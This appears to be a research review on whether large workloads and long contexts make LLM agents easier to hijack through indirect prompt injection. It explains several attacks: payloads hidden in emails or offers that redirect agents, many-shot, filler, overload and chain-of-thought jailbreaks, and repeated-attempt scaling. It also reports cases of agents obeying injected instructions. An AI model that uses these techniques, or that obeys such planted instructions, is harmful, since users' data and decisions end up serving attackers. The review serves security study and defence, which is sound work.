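# Do broad tasks and parallel work make AI agents easier to hijack?

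## How an AI agent is hijacked and what counts as load

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to do a job over many steps, rather than answer a single question as a chatbot would. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a program that takes in information from its surroundings, keeps a record of progress across turns, plans actions toward a goal, and changes things by messaging other agents or calling tools, which are software functions that can, for example, search a mailbox or book a room.

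Much of the text an agent reads during a task comes from strangers. An attacker can put an instruction into an email, a web page or a shared file and wait for somebody's agent to read it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named this attack indirect prompt injection and showed it working on Bing's chat assistant, among other systems. The hidden instruction is called the payload. An agent is hijacked when it carries out the payload, either instead of the user's task or alongside it.

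Users now give agents much bigger jobs, and the effect on the risk of hijacking is unclear. A heavy workload might weaken a model's resistance to payloads, or it might expose the agent to more payloads without changing its resistance. It might also make no difference, or even lower the risk, if an agent with many tasks of its own tends to ignore stray instructions. Looking closely at a single run helps distinguish these possibilities.

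### One run, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the hotel confirmation for a trip to Lisbon and put the check-in time in the calendar. The software around the model, called the runtime, combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request into one text, called the context. The context is the model's entire input when it chooses its next action. The model first calls a tool to search the mailbox for "Lisbon". The runtime runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the context. The model then processes the whole longer context and chooses another action, perhaps a tool call that creates a calendar entry, and the runtime adds that result too. This repeats until the model produces a final reply instead of a tool call.

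*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's loop with three functions. The model reads the context *c* and picks an action *a* = T_LLM(*c*). The runtime then updates the context to T_int(*a*, *c*) and the state of the outside world, *o*, to T_ext(*a*, *o*). The paper assumes an attacker who can write some of the material that T_int copies into *c*, but who doesn't control the user's request, the developer's instructions or the runtime. So if one of the Lisbon emails contains a line telling AI assistants to forward the user's passport scan, that line is in the context from the second action onward, alongside the user's request. Zhang and colleagues note that a payload can enter at an early read, stay in the context through several updates, and matter only when the agent reaches a step where it can send or change something.

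A model may follow an instruction in an email because instructions and data arrive as one stream of text. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, represents the context as a history {x, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ}, where x is the user's request and the rest alternates between the agent's observations and actions. The agent has no reliable way to treat x as an instruction and the observations only as data. SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command, looks similar. Engineers solved it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the typed text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece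 of a word) from the tokens so far, and nothing in that process separates commands from content.

Developers try to separate the parts of the stream by wrapping each in tags that mark it as user text, tool output and so on, and they train models to rank the user above the tools. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how strongly those tags affect the model's internal activations. They trained probes, small classifiers that read these activations, on identical passages in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag itself. Then they took a conversation with the open model gpt-oss-20b and put user tags around all of it, including the model's own reasoning. The probes still scored the reasoning as 85 percent "own reasoning" and 2 percent "user", because its style outweighed its tag. The same effect seems to drive agent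 hijacks, with payloads working better when they sound like the user. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attackers succeeded 2 percent of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about who was speaking, and 70 percent where they measured the most. This second result is a correlation, but it fits the first.

### Why a jailbreak is a different attack

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The confusion matters especially for load, because much of the evidence comes from jailbreak experiments.

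*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for web agents, distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by who is hostile. In a jailbreak, the user is malicious and the agent should refuse the request. In an injection, the user is benign but the environment is malicious, and the agent should keep working and ignore any instructions it finds there. To resist a jailbreak, a model has to recognise that a request is harmful. An injected request may be something the agent does routinely, such as forwarding an email, so resisting it requires recognising that it came from the wrong party.

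The request may not even look like an attack. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an imaginary provider control only the text attached to its own offer, on tasks that included travel. The text steered a GPT-5 assistant toward recommending that offer and justifying it from the user's own preferences. Even a model with perfect refusals would have had no reason to refuse any of this. Users' approval rate for the provider's offer rose by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in the three test environments. The users were other language models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real people would approve.

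Unlike a jailbreak, which the model always reads because it arrives in the user's own message, a payload in an email does nothing unless the agent opens the email. Load strongly affects whether the agent opens it.

Still, Ye and colleagues found the same confusion about who is speaking in chat jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted source. So if long prompts weaken refusals, they may also weaken resistance to injections, but that has to be tested separately.

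### Five kinds of load

A user might then give the assistant a bigger job, such as clearing the inbox and planning the whole Lisbon trip. Load is how much an agent handles in one job, and the load here is high in five ways.

- Context length is the amount of text the model has before it, which developers count in tokens. A few hundred emails plus the pages of some hotels can come to well over a hundred thousand.
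- The number of subtasks is the number of separate goals inside the request: unsubscribe from the newsletters, answer two colleagues, choose flights, book a hotel, block out the dates.
- The number of steps is how many times the loop goes round. Comparing hotels might take thirty tool calls even though it is one subtask.
- Retrieval volume is how many outside documents the agent pulls in, here emails, hotel pages and guest reviews.
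- Parallel agents are separate agents working on parts of the job at the same time, for instance one on the inbox and another on flights, with a lead agent combining what they report.

In real jobs these tend to grow together, which is why people talk about "busy" or "complex" tasks as if that were one quantity, but they can vary separately. Reading one enormous PDF adds a lot of text in hardly any steps, while checking a calendar fifty times adds many steps and hardly any text. Splitting the job among four agents can shorten each agent's context without changing the total number of documents.

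Not all of this load gives an attacker an opening. Any attacker can post a hotel review, but few can change the departure times in an airline's booking system. Exposure is the number of times the agent reads content that an attacker could have written. An agent can have a high load and little exposure if it works mostly in files that only its user can edit.

### Three chances multiplied

For a single planted payload, the risk breaks down as follows:

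chance of a hijack = chance that the agent reads the payload × chance that it obeys, having read it × chance that it manages to carry the payload out, having obeyed

"Obeys" here means that the agent starts to act on the payload. (Several payloads, or repeated meetings with the same one, give the attacker several tries, which needs some further arithmetic.)

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. It combines all three chances. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the first by counting only the runs in which the payload appears word for word in what the agent retrieved, which gives the success rate once read. The correction can be large. On the paper's coding tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the project's README and TODO files in under 5 percent of runs, and code and data files in 77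 to 88 percent. A payload in the README would have had a low attack success rate against that model mostly because the model rarely opened the file.

An attack's success rate once the agent has read the payload still depends on both whether the agent obeys and whether it manages to carry out the attacker's task. In their tool-use tests, Guo and colleagues classified the payloads that agents read but that failed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attempted the attacker's task and botched it in 18 percent of these failures. The newer GPT-5.4 never did, and instead ignored 67 percent of the failed payloads and explicitly refused 33 percent. So in that setting, the success rate once read is close to a pure measure of obedience for GPT-5.4, but not for GPT-4o.

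Hijacks of early web agents very often started but failed. Evtimov and colleagues found that agents began following the payload in 16 to 86 percent of cases and completed the attacker's goal in 0 to 17 percent. With OpenAI's o1, the figures were 86 and 17 percent, so about four in five hijacks failed after starting. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models are far more capable, and an agent that completes the user's tasks more reliably can also complete an attacker's more reliably.

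Load can push the three chances in different directions. An agent that opens more documents is more likely to come across the payload, but whether it is then more likely to obey is disputed. Load can also make the agent either less or more able to carry the payload out. A long context can leave a weak agent unable to do anything at all. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences, omits one set of tasks because its longer documents caused the tested agents to complete no tasks, "benign or injected". The attack success rate there would have been zero, which could have been mistaken for perfect security. But a broad job requires more tools, and an agent needs tools to carry out a payload. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, tried a defence that gives the agent only the tools its task calls for, and the attack success rate fell to 7.5 percent. The defence could not help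 in the 17 percent of cases where the user's task called for the same tools as the attack. An assistant that must send, book and pay in a single job will presumably be in that position more often.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how this can mislead. Models A and B behave identically on the small job of finding one hotel confirmation, and then each handles the inbox and the trip.

| Job | Reads | Obeys once read | Carries out | Attack success rate | Success rate once read |
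|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small job, A or B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 5.4% | 27% |
| Big job, model A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 12.6% | 14% |
| Big job, model B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 12.6% | 14% |

Load more than doubles the attack success rate but halves the success rate once the payload is read. This is because the agent reads the payload far more often under load, and each reading is less likely to end in a completed hijack. Neither rate can distinguish model A, which becomes harder to persuade under load, from model B, which becomes easier to persuade. Telling them apart requires recording whether the agent started following the payload's instructions as well as whether it finished.

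### AgentDojo, the standard test

Researchers most often measure this on AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four work settings, called suites: an office with email, a calendar and a cloud drive; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each suite has user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing every user task with every injection task in its suite gives 629 test cases, though *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairings.

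After each run, ordinary code scores the agent by checking the state of the simulated workplace, such as whether money was moved or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an effective payload might hijack the judge too. They report three numbers: the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present, the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker, and the attack success rate.

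The original scores are out of date, but they show why attack success should be read alongside task completion. The weakest of the ten models, Command R+, completed 25 percent of its tasks, and attackers succeeded against it less than 1 percent of the time. GPT-4o completed 69 percent, and attackers succeeded in 48 percent of cases. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection has worked. Capability does not fully explain the results, however, since Claude 3 Opus completed 67 percent of its tasks and attackers succeeded against it only 11 percent of the time. AgentDojo can also run each injection task by itself, as if the user had asked for it, to see whether the agent can do it at all. That check is useful, but it measures the agent's ability when it has no other task to do.

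AgentDojo's tasks are short, which is the main difficulty in using it to study load. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts an average of 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications per user task. The paper's own benchmark averages 7.1 steps and 3.2 applications, which is still modest compared with an afternoon of handling email and planning travel. A few AgentDojo tasks chain up to 18 tool calls, but the data in any one task stays under about 7,000 tokens. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan based on what it finds. In the rest, the agent can work out every action from the request before it reads anything an attacker could have altered, so a defence can score well just by holding the agent to that plan. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that such simple tasks foster a "false sense of security".

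A subtler limit is that AgentDojo puts payloads only in the outputs of tools that the user's task needs, so an agent doing its job properly will nearly always read them. This is sensible for comparing defences, but it keeps the chance of reading a payload close to one, and that is the chance load most obviously changes. The original version also did not include a user who gives the agent one task after another in the same context. Debenedetti and colleagues note that, in that setting, a payload could tell the agent to wait for a task that brings the right tools.

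Comparing a benchmark's longer tasks with its shorter ones doesn't isolate the effect of load, because the tasks also differ in many other ways. In AgentDojo's Slack suite, for example, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92 percent of cases, probably because the attackers controlled much of the text the tools returned. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with over 26,000 undefended attack runs on 19 models, plots each task's attack success against the number of files involved, but cautions that the plot cannot isolate an effect of breadth, because the task's identity, its difficulty and the attacks that fit it all vary together. Guo and colleagues took a more promising approach. They joined six to eight AgentDojo tasks into one long job, kept the original wording and moved the same payload from place to place. To measure load itself, an experiment also has to keep the payload's position fixed and change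 only how much else the agent has to do.

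## The case that load weakens a model's resistance

The claim that load weakens resistance concerns only the chance that an agent obeys a payload once it has read it. Suppose an agent does two jobs and in each one opens the same email containing a payload. The small job puts a dozen emails in the agent's context, while the big one puts in several hundred, plus many hotel pages. If load weakens resistance, the agent will obey the payload more often in the big job.

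People who expect this effect propose three mechanisms. First, the attention-dilution hypothesis holds that a language model spreads a fixed amount of attention over all the text so far at each step, so extra text leaves less for the few words that ought to trigger a refusal. Second, models continue patterns they find in their context, and a long context has room for more of a pattern. Third, developers probably do most of their safety training on short inputs, in which case a model with 150,000 tokens in its context is working in very different conditions from those in which it learned to refuse. All three could be true at once, and an attacker would then benefit simply because the user has a lot to do.

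Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from jailbreaks.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

The best-known demonstration involves pattern learning. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled a prompt with hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant helpfully answers harmful questions, added a new harmful question at the end, and sent it all as a single message. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256, on tasks that ranged from insulting the user to producing violent or deceitful content. Around 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open models give malevolent answers to a personality questionnaire. The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts tested, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

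The examples had to be varied, but they didn't have to match the final question. When the question asked for help with deception, examples drawn only from the "discrimination" category failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as matching ones.

Anil and colleagues found that the attack strengthens along a regular curve. They measured the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, so a lower value means a likelier answer. With *n* examples in the prompt, the average value follows a power law:

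−log P(harmful answer) = C·n^(−α) + K

C sets how unlikely the answer is after one example, and α sets how fast further examples make it more likely. K is the lowest the negative log-probability can go, however long the prompt gets. When K is zero, the law reduces to C·n^(−α), and the probability is e^(−C·n^(−α)). The next table uses invented values of C and α. The first results column shows an undefended model, and the other two show different ways a defence might change the curve.

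| Examples (n) | C = 4, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 4, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.03% | 2% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 10% |
| 1,024 | 88% | 78% | 14% |

Doubling C makes the model look almost perfectly safe on a short test, but the attacker gets back to 78 percent by using four times as many examples. Lowering α does nothing for the short test and a great deal for the long one. (The percentages suit a one-word answer. The probability of one exact wording of a long reply is always tiny, so for long replies the law tracks a trend and doesn't give a success rate.)

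Ordinary safety training had the effect shown in the middle column. Anil and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including training on many-shot attacks, and each time C rose while α stayed roughly the same. They also found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples, such as trivia and logic questions. This suggests the attack relies on the same ability that lets models learn from useful examples, which would make the vulnerability hard to remove. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had higher values of α, so they learned the bad pattern faster.

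Changing the prompt worked better than training. Putting warnings before and after a 205-example attack cut its success rate from 61 to 2 percent, while putting examples of refusals before the attack cut it only to 54 percent.

### Later fixes and newer models

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and then flattened it. (Panickssery also co-wrote the original paper.) They trained the model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of normal conversations and many-shot attacks that end in a proper refusal. Half of the training attacks used made-up speaker tags, because a company that hosts a model can strip the real tags out of a user's message, which forces an attacker to invent substitutes. Ackerman and Panickssery think this mixture is why their training changed the slope when the earlier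 attempts had not.

Two judge models rated 3 to 4 percent of the replies to 48-example insult attacks as appropriate before training, and 97 to 100 percent afterwards. The trained model could still learn a harmless task from examples as well as before, which is reassuring given the worry that a model can't keep this ability without also picking up bad behavior from examples.

However, the test stopped at 8,192 tokens. On one set of harmful questions, the attack was still gaining some strength as examples were added, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that it would start working again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times what they could fit into the model's context, but an agent can read that much email in an afternoon.

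*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats the examples in a many-shot jailbreak as a kind of temporary training within the context, and counters it by appending one fixed example of safe behaviour. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) used a shorter pattern attack against a much newer model, GPT-5.4, with a handful of examples presented as an abstract puzzle. A follow-up, *Cross Model Vulnerability to Involuntary In Context Learning Attacks IICL* (2026), gives the earlier study's success rate as 24 percent on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and as high as 100 percent in a controlled version.

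The security company Adversa AI ranked 100 models on this attack and got much lower figures for leading ones. The attack failed in all 250 attempts on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and worked once in 250 on GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting. It also failed every time on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, so a zero doesn't necessarily indicate progress. An attack that needs only a few examples is also weak evidence about the effect of load, since it fits easily into a short prompt.

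*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of automated jailbreak attack on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests, and some still got through. The study did not vary load, so it can't show whether a long context would have let more through.

### Filler with nothing harmful in it

A user's emails don't contain hundreds of examples of an assistant helping criminals, so ordinary work could weaken a model's resistance only if other text can weaken it too. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filling prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful questions and answers, harmless questions and answers, ordinary prose or meaningless dummy text, and then asking one of 50 clearly harmful questions. On Llama models, the harmless and meaningless fillers raised the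 attack's success as much as the harmful examples did, and sometimes more. Near the longest lengths, changing the number of examples while keeping the total length fixed made little difference.

These results are hard to explain by pattern learning alone. They fit better with the idea that safety training covers some long inputs and misses others. Before instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B behaved as pattern learning predicts, with harmful examples making it most vulnerable. After that training, the model resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable after harmless ones. Perhaps the training taught it to resist the known attack but not to refuse reliably after a lot of other text.

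Kim and colleagues' evidence that longer prompts weaken resistance is less clear than it first looks. Their main experiments opened with an attacker's instruction that gave the model a secret role. When the prompt opened with an ordinary, safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt neared their maximum length. Attack success also didn't rise steadily with length. Under the hostile instructions, it peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit. An overloaded context can't explain a peak at a thousand tokens, which is about two pages of text.

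In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 80 harmful requests from HarmBench on four models, without using a secret role. For each request, they picked out up to five keywords and had a model write harmless educational passages about them. The prompt consisted of the request followed by these passages, which never contained the answer.

| Model | Success with no filler | Success with relevant filler |
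|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% |

Mistral refused less often as the filler grew, but it also got worse at producing harmful content, so the attack became no more effective. Results for Gemini, the only commercial model of the four, barely changed. All four models are small or old by current standards, so the Llama figure can't be taken as an estimate for models people use as agents today.

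On Llama, filler made of random web-page code had much less effect than passages on the same subject as the request. Shah and colleagues suggest that a model attends to relevant text and largely skips the rest, so only relevant text draws attention away from the harmful words. If so, token counts are a poor measure of load. An agent that has read fifty pages about Lisbon hotels might be worse at judging a payload about a hotel booking than one that has read fifty pages of server logs.

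The position of the harmful request also mattered. At 20,000 tokens, attacks succeeded most often when the request came at the very start and considerably less often when it came at the end. Shah and colleagues point out that in safety training, a refusal usually comes right after the harmful request, and a long gap breaks that pattern. The position effect is some of the better evidence for the training mechanism, because the total length stayed the same.

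They also asked whether an attacker with a fixed number of tokens should use them on filler or on repeated attempts. Repeated attempts alone were never the best choice. With 10,000 tokens, the best amount of filler was about 1,000 tokens per attempt, and with 50,000 it was about 10,000. Filler therefore raised each attempt's chance of success enough to make up for having fewer attempts.

### Busywork before the request

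Two studies from October 2024 added tasks as well as text. This setup is closer to what people mean by a busy agent, although the tasks were deliberately pointless.

Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi (2024), in *Cognitive Overload Attack*, borrowed the idea of limited working memory from psychology. They disguised a harmful question by wrapping each letter in tags, and told the model to do up to six chores before answering, such as writing out numbers in words, multiplying them, and spelling the question backwards. When the final task was an ordinary one, writing code that draws an owl, the drawings got much worse as they added chores.

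In the headline results, the attack succeeded on 90 of 100 harmful questions for GPT-4 and 97 of 100 for Claude 3 Opus. But Upadhayay and colleagues tried the lightest load first, moved to a heavier one only after a failure, and started again with a reworded question if every load failed. They counted a success at any point in this sequence. Totals counted this way will rise with more attempts even if load has no effect, because each attempt is another chance to succeed.

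Some of Upadhayay and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss. On the same 100 questions, GPT-4 gave no harmful answers at the two lightest loads and 42 at the next one up. Claude 3 Opus showed the opposite pattern, with the attack succeeding 58 times at the lightest load, which suggests that much of the effect came from the disguise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted all the original loads. The team then designed new ones by trial and error and reached a 53 percent success rate, but by then they were searching for a working prompt as much as testing load.

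In *Harnessing Task Overload for Scalable Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave models a single lookup task whose size they could adjust. The model had to look up several entries in a table of random character codes, then carry out an instruction that included a harmful request. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate rose from 1 percent without the attack to 64 percent with it, as judged by a larger Llama model. On the older Llama 2 7B, it was only 0 to 6 percent.

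Asking for more lookups steadily raised the attack's success rate, but making the lookup table bigger did not, so the amount of work seems to have mattered more than the amount of text. Larger models also needed more work before the attack peaked. Qwen 2.5 3B reached 100 percent with two lookups, while the 32B version needed four to reach its peak. The same work barely affected performance on harmless requests, so it had not simply made the models worse at everything. Dong and colleagues conclude that safety behaviour fails under load before general ability does, which would leave an attacker with a model that is less likely to refuse but still capable.

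### Looking for dilution inside a model

Explanations based on working memory and computing resources are analogies, and models might fail after busywork for some other reason. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for a mechanism in the activations of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Despite the paper's title, the attack is a jailbreak. The prompt starts with a hard but harmless puzzle, such as a Sudoku, and ends with the harmful request, so the model works through pages of reasoning about the puzzle before it gets to the request.

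To measure refusal, the researchers first compared the open model Qwen3-14B's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and took the difference as a "refusal direction". This direction strongly affects whether the model refuses. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11 to 91 percent, and adding it on harmless requests cut compliance from 94 to 1 percent.

Zhao and colleagues then put the same puzzle in front of every request and cut the reasoning off at six lengths, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, the activations pointed less in the refusal direction for harmful requests but hardly changed for harmless ones. Attention also moved from the words of the harmful request to the words of the puzzle. Switching off particular attention heads, the components that direct attention, showed that some of them help cause the effect, which the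 researchers call "refusal dilution".

This is the best evidence for attention dilution, because it varies only length and measures the thing that is supposed to weaken. However, it concerns a model reasoning about a puzzle, and the measurements come mainly from one fairly small model, with a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b. Among commercial models, the attack succeeded 94 percent of the time on Claude 4 Sonnet and 99 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it used a system that kept rewriting the prompt in response to the target's refusals, so those rates can't be attributed to length alone. On GPT-5-mini, increasing reasoning made no clear difference, with success rates of 72, 76 and 68 percent at the minimal, low and high settings.

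### Do these results carry over to agents?

The closest of these experiments to an agent at work is in *When Refusals Fail*, where Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools. They padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens of random text, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. The request still came from a malicious user, but the padding contained no attack.

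The effect of longer contexts varied by model, so the results do not fit a general rule that long contexts weaken refusals. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused more as the context grew, from about 5 to about 40 percent of tasks. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80 percent and refused much less, though the paper reports a fall to about 10 percent in one place and to half the original rate in another. GPT-5 refused nearly everything at every length.

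Grok's ability collapsed as well, and at 200,000 tokens it scored zero even on harmless tasks. An agent in that state may no longer refuse an attacker's request, but it can't carry it out either. By contrast, Dong and colleagues found that models lost safety first and kept their ability. Their chores were short, so the difference may come from the length of the text or from the models.

Shah and colleagues also ran brief tests on agents. A GPT-4o browser agent carried out harmful tasks more often when the goal came at the start of its prompt than at the end. In initial experiments, OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the same request was part of a long working history. Both results support the idea that an agent's accumulated context can weaken its refusals, but again the harmful request came from the user.

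The argument is weakest where it extends these results to injections. The attacker writes every example in a many-shot attack, invents the chores in the overload attacks, and writes the filler and chooses where the request goes in the haystack attack. These experiments show that someone who controls a long prompt can exploit its length, but an honest user's workload isn't designed to do that. Experiments that keep an injection fixed while adding harmless text are a more direct test.

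An attacker could also supply the long context, using a huge web page full of examples or puzzles with a payload hidden at the end. If that works, though, it works on an agent with only one task, so it is a reason to worry about long documents from strangers rather than about busy agents.

Dilution could even protect an agent. In a jailbreak, the model has to answer the harmful request, so weaker attention to the request's harmful parts helps the attacker. But a payload is a line in one email among hundreds, and a model that attends to it less may overlook it. Shah and colleagues saw something like this with Qwen 2.5. When they put the harmful request in the middle of the filler, the model refused least often but also produced the fewest harmful answers, apparently because it lost track of the request. Attention to the user's original instructions can weaken too, though, and the outcome presumably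 depends on whether it weakens faster than attention to the payload.

More worryingly, pattern learning could weaken an agent's resistance even if the attacker supplies none of the examples. Suppose a user tells an agent to deal with everything in the inbox, and it carries out fifty emailed requests, such as sending a colleague a file or moving a meeting. The context now holds fifty examples of the agent doing what an email asked. If the next email contains the payload, the agent may follow that too. Anil and colleagues found that varied examples carry over to new topics, which makes this plausible. However, their experiments used harmful answers, and none of the studies above tested a run of legitimate requests followed by an injection.

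Current models have much higher baseline resistance than most of those in these experiments. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who wrote in July 2026 that Opus 5 is "very hard to prompt inject successfully". This is the developer's own description, and it concerns injections in general. It suggests a high C in the power law, but a model with a high C can still have a steep slope, which only tests that vary the load can measure.

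## The case that load gives attackers more chances

A large task could be riskier than a small one even if the agent resists each payload equally well in both. An agent that clears an inbox and compares forty hotels reads far more text from strangers than one that looks up a single booking, so it has more chances to be hijacked. How much the risk grows depends on how many of the extra documents contain a payload and how the chances add up over repeated readings.

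### Adding up the chances

Let *p* be the chance that one reading of a payload ends in a hijack. The agent comes through that reading safely with probability 1 − p. If the readings are independent, it comes through all *n* of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one hijack = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 percent, the chance of at least one hijack is about 10 percent after ten readings and 63 percent after 100. When that chance is small, it is close to n × p, so an agent that reads twice as many payloads is about twice as likely to be hijacked.

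The formula fails when p varies between pairings of agent and payload. Suppose a tenth of pairings succeed 10 percent of the time and the rest never succeed. The average is still 1 percent, but an attacker who makes 100 tries at each pairing will succeed at least once in only about 10 percent of pairings, and more tries will barely raise that share. The next table compares two invented cases, one where p is the same for every pairing and one with this split, with a third in between, where success rates vary smoothly and many are close to zero (a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 49.5). The average success rate on a single try is 1 percent in every column.

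| Tries at each pairing | Every pairing succeeds 1% of the time | Rates vary, many near zero | A tenth succeed 10% of the time, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 78% | 10% |

The columns barely differ at ten tries, so a short test can't tell an attacker (or a developer) which one applies.

A busy agent's risk also depends on whether the payloads differ from each other. If one agent reads 100 different payloads, each drawn at random from the mixture in the last column, each has an independent 1 percent chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is back to 63 percent. The 10 percent figure applies when the agent reads the same payload 100 times. So a hundred emails written by a hundred different attackers are much more dangerous than a hundred copies of one attacker's template, even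 if the average success rate is the same.

Even with varied payloads, the readings may not be independent, because an agent usually reads them all in one context. It might become more suspicious after spotting one injection, or more likely to obey another after obeying the first. A payload from an early reading can also take effect at a later step, so one reading can give the attacker more than one chance.

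### Why average success climbs slowly

Researchers saw this variation first in jailbreaks. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker makes up to N attempts at getting an answer to the same harmful request, and succeeds if any one of them works. Averaged over many requests, the success rate followed a power law: its negative logarithm was about a·k^(−b) after *k* attempts, where a and b are constants for a given model. (The many-shot jailbreaking law has the same form, but there the count is of examples inside one prompt.)

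Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this power law is odd. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The negative logarithm of that is roughly (1 − p)^k when k is large, so it should shrink exponentially, much faster than a power law. They tested this with 159 harmful requests to Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama models, and each request did behave exponentially by itself.

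The average failure rate falls more slowly because some requests have tiny success rates. After a thousand attempts, the easy requests have all succeeded, and the remaining failures come almost entirely from the hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent b appears only if the density of single-attempt success rates p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. A small b means that many requests are nearly impossible, so the average failure rate falls slowly. In the middle column of the table above, b is 0.5.

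Llama 3 8B was an exception, but it fits the explanation. Every request succeeded against it within the attempts allowed, so no very hard requests slowed the average, and the attack success rate rose faster than any power law.

This matters when extrapolating from a small test. In 100 tries, a pairing that succeeds once in 5,000 usually looks the same as one that never succeeds, but the number of such pairings determines the overall success rate at 10,000 tries. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a distribution to the success rates of individual requests, accounting for how many are too low for the test to detect, and using it to calculate the long-run curve. On simulated data, this estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the usual method's error.

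All of this evidence comes from jailbreaks and mathematics problems. The same arithmetic applies to injections, but the share of agent-payload pairings with success rates near zero could be quite different.

### Two public competitions

The largest sets of repeated injection attempts come from two competitions on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier one, which ran for a month in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models and were tested in 44 scenarios with simulated tools.

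Participants could either type attacks to the agent as its user or use indirect injections, which are placed in text the agent reads while working. The direct attacks succeeded 5.7 percent of the time and the indirect ones 27.1 percent. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, such as misusing a tool, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2 percent of the time and indirect ones 36.8 percent. This is a concern for agents that read a lot, because they have more exposure to the kind of attack that succeeded more often. But participants chose which kind to use, so they may have used indirect attacks mainly where they expected them to work.

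The 27.1 percent is not a value of p either, because the organisers divided successes by user sessions, and people presumably often tried several times in one session. Dividing the roughly 62,000 successes by all 1.8 million attempts gives only about 3.4 percent, and that figure combines direct and indirect attacks.

The organisers then picked 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. They counted a scenario's target behaviour as broken once any attack had worked.

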